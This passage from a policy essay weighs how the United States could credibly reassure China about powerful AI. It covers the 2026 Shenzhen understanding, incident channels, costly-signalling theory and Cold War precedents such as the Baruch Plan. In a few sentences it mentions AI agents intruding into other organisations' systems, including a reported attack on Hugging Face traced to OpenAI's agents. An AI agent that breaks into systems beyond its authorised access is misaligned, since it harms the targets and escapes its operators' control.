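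Preventing misunderstandings would help if Beijing mistook an accident for an attack, but not if it understood American policy correctly and disliked it. The promise about decoupling is also too vague to test. When the Commerce Department restricted remote access to chips six days later, an American official could call the restriction de-risking and a Chinese official could call it decoupling.

After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent described an understanding that sounds more substantial, but he gave more than one version of it in a single interview. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In another, quoted by Frudd, the requirement applies only to launching a "major military operation". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the decision to start a campaign.

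The Chinese account supports neither version. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and make sure it "always remains under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he had used much the same language at the White House in September. In Xinhua's report, Trump refers to AI only when he calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The report doesn't mention military decisions. VOA adds that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

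Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into a specific agreement. Or Xi may have agreed, and his officials may have preferred not to publicise it because the Chinese military has its own plans for automation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. In either case, Beijing has not publicly claimed the understanding as an American promise. It did publish Trump's statement that he does not support Taiwan's independence, which is the kind of remark it will want to quote later.

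Both sides had confirmed that the dialogue would meet again on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese daily UDN. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary published on 24 November in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri wanted the governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system. It remains unclear whether the session took place and, if it did, what came of it.

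### Could China see a breach, and would it cost anything?

The table applies the three tests to each exchange.

| Exchange | In writing? | Could China see an American breach? | Would a breach cost the United States anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Separate accounts | There was no promise to break | No |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Yes, by both governments | Hardly | Only the added danger to itself |
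| Agreement to hold a dialogue, May 2026 | Yes, by the Chinese; Bessent spoke of a "protocol" in an interview | Yes, if no talks followed | Some embarrassment |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Yes, in two texts without detailed rules | Yes for the dialogue, sometimes for the channel | Embarrassment, and less trust in later denials |
| Bessent's speech, November 2026 | Yes, by the Treasury | No, because the terms are too vague | No |
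| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | No | Hardly | No |

Most of the promises that China can check are promises to talk. It can see whether American officials attend a meeting, but not how the Pentagon uses AI. A drone strike looks much the same from the ground whether an officer approved the target individually or as part of a list of 200 the night before. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen understanding.

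The incident channel is a partial exception. If Chinese engineers traced an intrusion to an American laboratory and Washington had sent no warning, Beijing would know that the channel had failed but not why. Washington might have been honest, because the laboratory might not yet have known it was responsible, as in July before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. A reporting deadline that started when the company found out would be fairer than one that started with the attack, but China would then have to establish when the company found out.

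### A president and his successors

Even a detailed written promise needs someone with the authority to keep it. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Chinese observers also pay attention to Trump himself. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told the Global Times that Republican losses in the midterm elections had not altered Trump's basic approach to China. That approach can reassure Beijing only while Trump is president, and his term ends in January 2029.

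A new president can quickly undo a predecessor's AI policy. In October 2023, Biden signed an executive order requiring companies training the largest models to tell the federal government about their training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order was not a promise to China, but if Biden had assured Xi that the US government was monitoring American AI labs, the revocation would have removed much of the basis for that assurance.

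The Iran nuclear deal is a more painful example for Beijing, because China was a party to it. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The deal was long and detailed, with inspectors and automatic penalties for Iranian cheating. President Obama did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty. Before the negotiators had finished, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. The following year the United States sanctioned a Chinese state oil trader, Zhuhai Zhenrong, for buying Iranian oil.

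A written deal with good inspection can still fail if the inspectors watch only one side. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal openly, so no inspector was needed to detect it, but the consequences for Washington were too small to deter it from leaving. Iran could respond only by breaking its own limits, as it began to do in 2019, and the other parties could only protest.

A treaty would have been politically harder to leave, but a president could still have left it. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Moscow in 1972, and George W. Bush withdrew from it 30 years later on six months' notice, without asking the Senate. He broke no promise, because both countries had accepted a clause that allowed withdrawal, but Chinese lawyers reading an AI treaty with the United States would look first for a similar clause.

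These cases don't show that American commitments are worthless, since no administration has repudiated the Lima statement, for example. Reversals can also favour China, as when Trump scrapped one of Biden's main chip export rules and later allowed sales of the H200. A Chinese official might reasonably conclude that American policy is unstable and could shift either for or against China, which is less frightening than steady hostility but makes planning hard.

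A president can't bind his successors, and how much that matters depends on when powerful AI arrives. If American laboratories build it in 2028, Trump's intentions will matter a great deal, and his successor's may come too late to affect the first decisions. If they build it in 2032, nothing Trump told Xi in Shenzhen will help. Chinese planners don't know which to expect, and they also have to allow for the possibility that a president will change his mind once he has the advantage.

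### Congress and California

Congress can make promises that last longer than a president's, because a later president can't repeal a statute alone, though he may interpret it loosely. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress stated a policy of human control over nuclear decisions, which is a start but creates few enforceable duties. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgement as the armed forces adopt AI. Frudd reports that neither has passed. If either did, the Shenzhen understanding would have some support in American law, whatever Bessent and Xi meant by it.

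Congress has shown more interest in restricting China than in reassuring it. MacCarthy and Schonander mention members who want tough new limits on chip sales and on who may use American technology in foreign data centres. But some members want to slow AI down. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. Such a ban would reassure Beijing more than any summit could, but its supporters would have to pass it over the objections of a president who has vowed not to let anyone "stifle" the technology.

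State governments might also offer assurances. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation with China might be slow, but that California could go first and build mutual trust. Several leading AI laboratories have their headquarters in California, and the state already requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to its own authorities. But California can't make a treaty with China, and it has no say over the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. So although it could help show that American AI is unlikely to cause an accident, it couldn't promise that Washington won't use AI as a weapon.

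### Promises by companies

The companies understand their systems best, and some have made promises of their own. Anthropic had said since 2023 that it would pause development if its safeguards fell short of what its models required. In February 2026 it dropped that unilateral pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If the competitor is Chinese, the policy restrains Anthropic less as China catches up, which is when both sides would be most tempted to cut corners.

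Anthropic had a defensible reason for dropping its old pledge, since a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. In November it chose to delay a training run even though the pledge was gone. But Chinese officials can't infer from that choice what the company will do next time, when a delay might be more damaging or different people might be in charge.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was an attempt to get promises from the whole industry. Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed it on 29 September 2026, four days after the White House announced the dialogue with China. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It is voluntary, and no court can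 enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*.

The accord is easier to check than the Shenzhen understanding because an outside auditor might catch a company breaking its word. But the companies made their promises to the American president, not to China, and he can release them. The accord is also aimed at careless companies, so a laboratory could pass every audit and still sell the Pentagon a system designed to find Chinese missile launchers.

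A company also can't promise what its government will do. On 12 June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic an export control order restricting foreign access to two models. Anthropic then withdrew one of them, Claude Fable 5, from public use, three days after releasing it. MacCarthy and Schonander report that by mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. The episode showed that the executive branch can control a laboratory's product within days. That power would make a president's promise about the laboratories more credible in the short run, but it would also let him reverse the promise within weeks, and a company that had pledged to serve Chinese customers could do little about it.

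### Are weak agreements worth having?

The assurances since 2024 are weak by the three tests. Many specialists would object that the tests are too demanding this early, because governments need regular contact before they can make stronger agreements.

The Lima statement came six months after Geneva and gave unofficial talks a starting point that both governments had approved. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* describes American and Chinese experts building on the statement to discuss how AI relates to nuclear weapons. They also worked through exercises on non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently. Officials would have to understand these subjects before they could write useful rules.

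Official talks have a poorer record than unofficial ones. The Geneva talks had no second session under Biden and did not resume until Trump had been back in office for 20 months. The Straits Times noted in May that little cooperation had followed the Lima statement. Unofficial contacts survived the change of president better, but the experts who take part in them can't make commitments on anyone's behalf.

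MacCarthy and Schonander make the most detailed case for modest official talks. They want officials and technical experts to meet regularly and compare how they test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Neither side would make its own precautions depend on the other's. The agenda would exclude chip controls, Chinese access to American models, and any pressure on China to stop releasing its own models openly. MacCarthy and Schonander disagree with Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, who thinks the talks should aim for agreements that constrain Chinese AI and place modest limits on American AI. They also think it is too early to hope, as the industry analyst Paul Triolo does, for agreed red lines on matters such as cyber operations and military escalation.

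Those who want to pursue AI safety without bargaining argue that bargains would turn each topic into a weapon in the wider rivalry. If Americans used safety talks to press China about open models, for example, Beijing would see an attempt to hold back its industry. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who calls this approach "AI safety in parallel", adds that safety work needs continuous effort, and that a government that does it as a half-hearted concession will do it badly. As a rough rule for what to share, Sheehan (2026) suggests in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that Americans should probably want even an adversary to have a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable.

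Sheehan doesn't think the talks depend on trust. Americans can't take Chinese officials' word that they take a risk seriously, but a long technical conversation often reveals whether the other side has really worked on the problem. Likewise, Chinese engineers who spent two days asking Americans how they test for runaway agents would learn things that a press release couldn't tell them. They might also stop assuming that American laboratories were ignoring safety in order to win, which would remove one reason for China to do the same.

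This is a good argument for talks about accidents. Each government takes parallel precautions for its own benefit, so they don't need an enforcement clause and may outlast a change of president. The approach is much weaker as reassurance about American intentions, because a government that planned to dominate China would also test its models carefully and attend the meetings. Sheehan does not claim otherwise. He wants each side to be confident that the other understands the risks, not to be confident in the other's goals.

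Beijing could still learn more from the incident channel than from the talks, provided Washington uses the channel even when doing so is embarrassing. Suppose an American laboratory's AI agents broke into a Chinese company, and American officials reported it before China had noticed. The officials would be admitting fault to a rival and inviting demands for the laboratory's records. Such a report would give Chinese officials a reason to believe the next one, though it would not show what the United States would do with a decisive advantage.

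## Why costly signals may fail when one side expects to dominate

When a government admits an embarrassing accident to a rival, it sends a costly signal, because the rival can learn something about the government from the harm it is willing to accept. Other costly signals work by changing what a government will later want to do. If Chinese leaders are sure that the United States will end up dominant, most such signals may fail, however much the United States sacrifices to send them, but much smaller sacrifices could be enough if Chinese leaders are unsure.

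### Four ways to pay for a promise

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders *tie their hands* when they do something that will make them suffer if they later break their word. For example, a president who publicly promises to defend an ally risks punishment from voters if he abandons it, which Fearon calls an *audience cost*. Leaders *sink costs* when they pay for the signal up front, for example by mobilising troops, which uses up money whether or not a war follows.

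These two kinds differ in when the government bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what it does afterwards. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of signal. *Installment costs* come later, whatever the government does. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost, which Quek estimates at about $260 million a year for a NATO base. *Reducible costs* come first, but the government can recover some of them by keeping its word. A government that threatens war and builds bomb shelters recovers some of their cost if it does fight, because fewer of its people die.

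*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives AI examples of each kind.

| Kind of signal | When does the government pay? | Does the price depend on its later conduct? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
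| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems, or accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the price by keeping its word | Investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

Whether a costly signal works depends on the promise it is meant to support. An interpretable model is easier to correct, which offsets the cost of building it, so investing in one supports a promise to build reliable systems. But the United States would get the same benefit if it used the model to subdue China, so as support for a promise of restraint, the investment is closer to a sunk cost.

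Quek tested the four kinds of costly signal on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory. The threat had cost the country, or would cost it, 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Respondents then rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry it out. Raising the cost from 0 to 2 made a significant difference for only one of the four kinds, reducible costs, where the average rating rose from 3.11 to 4.04. It reached 4.95 when the cost was 10.

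A low-cost signal may therefore be no better than words, unless the government can recover the cost by doing what it said it would. But the advantage of reducible costs is smaller than it looks, because they started from the lowest rating, and at the highest cost tied hands were rated almost as high, at 4.91. Respondents were also judging a threat, which the other side can test within days by refusing to give way. But China could test an American promise of restraint only after the United States had gained the power to break it.

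### How small risks can build trust

Costly signals can work between states that deeply distrust each other. Kydd (2000) showed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes a model in which two states meet twice. Each time, both choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A benign state does best when both cooperate, while a hostile state does best when it defects and the other cooperates. Neither state knows which kind it is facing.

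A hostile state could cooperate in the first round to win trust and then exploit that trust in the second, but it would have to give up its first chance to exploit the other side. If the stakes in the first round are high enough, a hostile state exploits the other side immediately and so reveals itself, but if they are too high, even a benign state is afraid to cooperate. Kydd showed that there is always a range of stakes in between at which benign states cooperate and hostile ones don't, however little the two sides trust each other at the start.

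With the payoffs from Yoder and Haynes's experiment, the first round's stakes must be between two-thirds and twice the second's if each side thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is benign. If each puts the chance at one in ten, the first round's stakes must be 20 to 25 percent of the second's. Deeper distrust therefore calls for a smaller first step and leaves less room for misjudging its size.

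Some realists doubt that governments could ever find the right size for a gesture. They argue that it will be either too dangerous for a frightened state to make or so safe that a hostile one will make it too, which they call a "Goldilocks problem". Yoder and Haynes tested this claim with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played Kydd's game for small sums of money. Riskier gestures were more informative, as benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves when the stakes were lowest and nearly 85 percent when they were highest. But when trust was low, pairs of benign players still ended up in conflict 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at stakes where the theory predicted much better results.

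The experiment suggests that small steps help, though less than Kydd's model predicts. Reassurance would be harder still in a rivalry over powerful AI, because a hostile state in Kydd's model reveals itself only if there is something worth taking in the first round. The United States can't use AI to dominate China today, so an American government that hoped to do so later would lose little by behaving well now. Yoder's *The Uncertainty of Decline* describes the conventional view that rising states hide hostile aims while they are relatively weak. The United States is not weak, but it would have the same reason to hide such aims if it expected a decisive advantage later.

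This problem is worse because so much is at stake in the last step. If the first step must be worth at least a fifth of the last, and the last is control over China's future, the first step would have to be bigger than anything the two governments are now discussing.

### When an aggressive government would pay more

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's model to this situation. Fearon's state wants to show that it will fight, while theirs wants to show that it would leave a decisive advantage unused. The game has four steps:

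1. The United States is either restrained or aggressive. It knows which, but China knows only the odds.
2. The United States chooses a signal and its price.
3. China sees the signal and either attacks or waits. An attack ends the game.
4. If China waits, the United States gains a decisive advantage and either exploits it or leaves it unused.

The model uses letters for the payoffs, but numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose that an aggressive American government would gain 100 from dominating China, that a war would cost each side 20, and that China would lose 80 if the United States dominated it. Peace counts as zero. Before any signalling costs, the payoffs are:

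| Outcome | Restrained United States | Aggressive United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| China attacks | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| China waits and the United States dominates it | 0 | 100 | −80 |
| China waits and the United States leaves its advantage unused | 0 | 0 | 0 |

China would rather wait if it faces a restrained government and attack if it faces an aggressive one. A restrained government therefore wants to prove that it is restrained.

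Suppose the restrained government tries a sunk cost, such as an enormous gift to an international research fund. It would give up to 20 to avoid a war in which it would lose 20. An aggressive government would give up to 120, because peace saves it the 20 and also lets it gain 100 from dominance. It can therefore match any gift the restrained government is willing to make. A larger gift doesn't help, because any gift large enough to deter the aggressive government would deter the restrained one first. In this model, a gift of 50 should alarm China, because only an aggressive government would think it worth making.

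Installment costs fail for the same reason. An aggressive government would gladly bear costs totaling 50, spread over yearly installments, if they kept China from reacting until that government could gain 100.

A penalty for breaking the promise works differently, because it falls only on a government that breaks its word. If exploiting its advantage were worth 100 to an aggressive government, a penalty of 60 would still leave it 40 ahead, so it would exploit the advantage. A penalty of 100 or more would leave it nothing to gain, and China could safely wait.

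China would not learn which kind of government it faced, since both kinds would make the promise and keep it. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating commitments from signals, which earlier scholars had often confused. A large enough penalty for breaking the promise works as a commitment even though it fails as a signal. Chinese leaders would only have to believe that Americans would lose by breaking their word, not that Americans were good.

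In one case, a penalty does reveal the government's type, though the result isn't reassuring. Suppose an aggressive government fears it will lose 30 if it leaves its advantage unused, because China will catch up and become dangerous. With a penalty of 130, it would lose 30 whether it kept the promise or broke it. It would rather refuse to make the promise and go to war, losing only 20. China would learn from the refusal that the government was aggressive, but by then the two countries would be about to go to war.

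A reducible cost could be a deposit that the United States would get back for good behaviour. It too has to be worth at least 100. But the model assumes that the United States loses its deposit if China attacks anyway, which would bring the American loss to 120. The United States would therefore have to trust China not to attack before China had any reason to return that trust.

Patell and Guest also consider steps that would make domination impossible rather than costly, which they call *foreclosure guarantees*. If China could confirm such a guarantee, it would no longer matter how much the United States stood to gain from domination. But China would have to confirm that no dangerous system existed anywhere in the United States, which is much harder than inspecting a system that Americans had chosen to show.

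### What a penalty is worth to a dominant state

Governments can agree to forfeit very large sums, but the penalty has to be worth 100 to the United States when it has a decisive advantage, not when it makes the promise. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift problem*.

Suppose the United States deposited $1 trillion abroad, roughly 3 percent of its current annual output. If powerful AI made the American economy ten times larger, the deposit would be worth only 0.3 percent of annual output. The same AI might also make domination easier and more profitable, and a dominant United States might be able to take the deposit back by force.

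Audience costs have a similar weakness. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise later, by refusing to sign agreements or by joining the other side. A state that could impose its preferred outcomes on everyone would need agreements and allies much less.

Domestic audiences might still have power over an American president. *Domestic Institutions and Credible Signals* ties a country's capacity to generate audience costs to whether alternative rulers are available and how hard it is to mobilise against the current one. By that standard the United States should be well able to generate them, because it holds regular elections and has an organised opposition. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit.

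The evidence on audience costs is mixed. Patell and Guest cite *International reputation costs and assurances* (Takei 2025), a survey experiment on East Asia which concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. They also cite Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), who found that a reputation for restraint makes a state's assurances more believable. But Quek quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who studied a dozen great-power crises and found "little evidence" that audience costs were crucial in any of them.

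Trachtenberg studied crises in which leaders needed others to believe their threats, so his doubts don't refute Takei's finding about assurances. But Takei's experiment can't establish whether that finding would hold for powerful AI. People who dislike a broken promise in a survey may feel differently when breaking it seems to have made their country permanently safe, and no experiment can show foreign respondents what it is like to face a state they can no longer punish.

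Some audience cost would probably remain. An American government might prefer to be admired for outgrowing its rivals rather than rule them as a tyrant, and many of its own officials and citizens would object to domination. Patell and Guest think this cost alone is unlikely to make a promise credible. In the example, the penalty might be 20 or 40, well short of 100.

### Promises that outlast intentions

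The model also depends on a restrained government staying restrained, but a new president may take office or the current one may change their mind. This is called the *type shift problem*. Patell and Guest add that Chinese leaders may expect power to corrupt American intentions. No American official has ever held a decisive advantage over every other country, so even a long record of moderation is weak evidence of how an official would behave with one.

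They calculate that China would wait as long as the chance that the United States will dominate it is no more than 25 percent. China's expected loss is 80 times that chance if it waits and 20 if it attacks, so the two are equal when the chance is 20/80.

Suppose that each change of president carries a 15 percent chance of bringing in a government that would dominate China, and that China would attack if the total risk exceeded 25 percent. If the American advantage lasted through only one change, the risk would stay below that threshold. If it lasted through two, the risk would rise to about 28 percent, and China would attack even if it fully trusted the current president.

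Patell and Guest say this drift can defeat a tied-hands promise. Under their payoffs, though, a penalty of 100 would restrain a newly aggressive government as firmly as one that had been aggressive all along, because it lowers the payoff from aggression whatever the government's character. Drift is dangerous when the penalty is too small, when a later government cancels it, or when that government wants domination more than its predecessors did. All of these are plausible, especially if the penalty shrinks as American power grows.

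The United States has to keep the promise only until China catches up. If Chinese leaders expect that to take three years, they would be relying on one or two American presidents to keep it.

### When China isn't sure

The argument so far has assumed that China is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage, which is the hardest case for reassurance. But Chinese leaders are probably unsure about each step that would lead to US domination, and each doubt makes waiting less risky for them.

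Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50 percent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage. If it can, they think there is a 60 percent chance that the United States will get it first, and a 90 percent chance that the United States would then use it to dominate China. Multiplying these gives a 27 percent risk of domination, which is just above the 25 percent limit, so China attacks. If American conduct lowered the 90 percent figure to 70, the risk would fall to 21 percent and China would wait, even though its leaders would still think the United States would probably abuse such an advantage.

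A penalty far below 100 could produce this change if aggressive governments differ in how much they want to dominate China. Suppose that of 100 possible American governments, 10 are restrained, 20 are mildly aggressive and would gain 30 from domination, and 70 would gain 100. With no penalty, 90 would dominate China. A penalty of 40 would deter the mildly aggressive ones, leaving 70. If every aggressive government would gain 100, the same penalty would deter none of them.

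The penalty doesn't have to be certain either. A risk-neutral government would treat an even chance of losing 80 like a sure loss of 40. Any remaining audience costs, a partly enforceable law and a deposit that might be hard to recover could therefore each add to the expected penalty, even if none would stop a determined government. Patell and Guest recommend combining measures for this reason, and the calculation supports their recommendation as long as Chinese leaders are close to the limit.

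The 25 percent limit assumes that domination would be four times as bad for China as war. If Chinese leaders thought it 20 times as bad, because it would end Party rule, they would accept a risk of only 5 percent. To get the risk that low in this example, the United States would have to persuade them that the chance it would abuse a decisive advantage was less than 17 percent, and a penalty of 40 would not be enough to do that.

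The model assumes that domination would be worse for China than war, but Chinese leaders may not see it that way. If they expected a nuclear war to be at least as bad as domination, they would never attack, whatever they thought of the United States. Reassurance would then matter only for other reasons, such as discouraging a reckless race.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, China has only two choices, and an attack always succeeds. A real attack on American data centres might merely delay the project. If an attack had only a 50 percent chance of stopping the United States, China would still lose 20 by attacking but would remove only half the danger. The risk of domination would then have to exceed 50 percent, rather than 25 percent, for an attack to make sense.

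Sabotage also changes the calculation, because it would do China less harm than war. Suppose retaliation for a cyberattack would do China 2 units of harm, and the attack would cut the risk of domination by a fifth. The attack would then be worthwhile whenever that risk was above 12.5 percent. American promises that reduced the risk from 27 to 21 percent might prevent a war in the basic model and still leave China with good reason to sabotage American laboratories.

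China can also protect itself by means short of war. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) models a declining state that responds to a rising one with limited containment. This gives a hostile rising state less reason to fake cooperation, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* finds that a state that always rewards cooperation gets more of it, but that this cooperation is weaker evidence of good intentions because hostile states also cooperate to collect the rewards.

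Some forms of Chinese self-protection would also reduce what the United States could gain by domination. If China made its nuclear forces harder to destroy and the American gain fell from 100 to 40, a penalty of 40 would deter even the most aggressive government in the example. If China's possible loss also fell from 80 to 40, China could tolerate a 50 percent risk before attacking. Americans who want China to believe their promises therefore have some reason to welcome Chinese precautions they would ordinarily dislike.

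But these precautions can contribute to a security dilemma, which the model can't capture because it treats only American intentions as uncertain. American leaders would also want assurances from China. Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, argue that limited conflict can help potential adversaries build trust and avoid a larger conflict. That might be true of trade restrictions or minor cyber operations, but limited conflict would be a dangerous way to build trust between two nuclear powers whose AI systems can already break into networks by accident.

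The model also limits the United States to two choices, complete domination or complete restraint, which leaves out lesser abuses such as coercion over Taiwan. A penalty that applied only to domination would not discourage those lesser abuses, so Chinese leaders who cared about both would gain less from the promise than the model predicts.

Finally, the model assumes that China sees the size of every penalty and judges it correctly. Real Chinese officials may discount friendly gestures out of bias, and they would have to guess how much a penalty would matter to an American government with powers that no government has yet had. An American official who knew that a promise would bind his successors might have no way to prove it. Disclosure can help, but CSET notes that transparency meant as a signal can conflict with security. If China learned how a safeguard worked, it might also learn how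 to get around the safeguard or build the system behind it.

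## Cold War attempts to prove peaceful intent

American and Soviet leaders spent four decades trying to judge each other's intentions, and occasionally one tried to prove that his own were peaceful. Historians have since read some of the private records, so in a few cases they can compare what a government offered with what its rival believed.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, offered to give them up. His plan built on an American report from that March, which proposed an international authority with a worldwide monopoly over the dangerous parts of atomic energy (Atomic Archive, *The Beginnings of the Cold War*). Baruch added automatic punishment for violators. The United States would destroy its whole stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other state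 could build a bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

Under this plan the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The United States would then have made an enormous sacrifice, but Moscow had no way to make sure that it would. On 1 July, 17 days after Baruch's speech, the American military tested an atomic bomb on a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll.

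The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, had already answered with a plan that reversed the order. Countries that joined would ban the bomb and destroy any they had within six months, according to the encyclopedia article *Baruch Plan*. The United States would then have disarmed before anyone could check whether Stalin was building a bomb, which he had been doing since August 1945.

Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, told the UN in October that Baruch's plan was a device for keeping the American atomic monopoly. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, his private cables to Stalin were largely about how the Soviet position looked. One of the delegation's scientific advisers had warned that the position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Molotov therefore asked to add a call for permanent international inspection, and Stalin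 agreed within two days, while continuing his secret atomic bomb project.

On 31 December the commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked them. The vote gave Soviet leaders reason to expect that any new atomic authority would side with the United States.

Historians still debate whether the United States ever expected the Baruch Plan to pass. OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, stresses that the Americans, who had sent most of their troops home, would not give up the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe, and that the Soviets would not give up their UN veto. The Carnegie Endowment puts more weight on Stalin's unwillingness to accept limits on Soviet sovereignty.

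Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. If so, a different order of steps would not have saved the plan. But Gromyko was only one witness, speaking decades later, and Baruch's offer contained nothing that could have changed Stalin's mind. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) draws lessons from the episode for later technologies and finds that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. Baruch had broad support, but not from the Soviet government, whose consent he needed most.

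### Nixon renounces biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack, without asking for anything in return. Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, write that both the United States and the Soviet Union had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. A few months later Nixon also gave up research on toxins for military use, largely because of the biologist Matthew Meselson, according to Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. The military then destroyed its stocks while American and foreign reporters watched.

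Soviet leaders instead set up a second, far larger programme, which used genetic engineering to make germs deadlier (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). It ran for some 20 years, in breach of the 1972 convention that banned such weapons.

Zilinskas lists distrust of Nixon's decision among the causes. KGB officers told scientists in the secret laboratories that the Americans were still working on biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. The usual story was that the government laboratories had closed, but the work had moved to universities and companies. This was almost impossible to refute because, even if reporters watched soldiers destroy germs at one site, nobody could watch every laboratory in the United States.

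In August 1972 four Soviet officials, led by the health minister Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons buildings that the Americans were turning into cancer laboratories. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. It probably came too late to affect the Soviet decision, which Zilinskas dates to between 1969 and 1971.

American intelligence may also have undermined the president's signal. The historian Raymond Garthoff says that a Soviet general spying for the Americans gave Moscow false reports that the United States had kept a secret programme. If Garthoff is right, some Soviet distrust was a reasonable response to American lies.

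It is unclear how much of the distrust was sincere. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence saw enough raw material to know that the American programme had ended, but did not necessarily pass this on. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for weapons. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who lobbied hardest for the new programme, wanted to catch up with Western biology. He supposedly said the Party would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon.

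The Soviet decision papers are still secret, and most of the evidence comes from scientists who were too junior to see them, so historians can't say whether Soviet leaders misread Nixon or simply wanted the weapons. Either way, his signal had to pass through officials who, like PLA officers today, had something to gain from the American threat.

### Gorbachev's concessions, 1985–1991

In August 1985, five months after coming to power, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. This first gesture persuaded few people in Washington. Reagan declined, and Soviet testing resumed in February 1987. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) counts 61 Soviet tests and 62 American ones from 1984 through 1987, so the Soviet Union conducted only one fewer test than the United States in those years despite its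 19-month pause.

The Soviet Union gave up much more in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, which abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, with inspectors from the other side present. Gorbachev had made large concessions on verification to get the treaty, according to the National Security Archive (2018), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983. When a reporter asked him about the phrase in Moscow in May 1988, he said he had been talking about another time.

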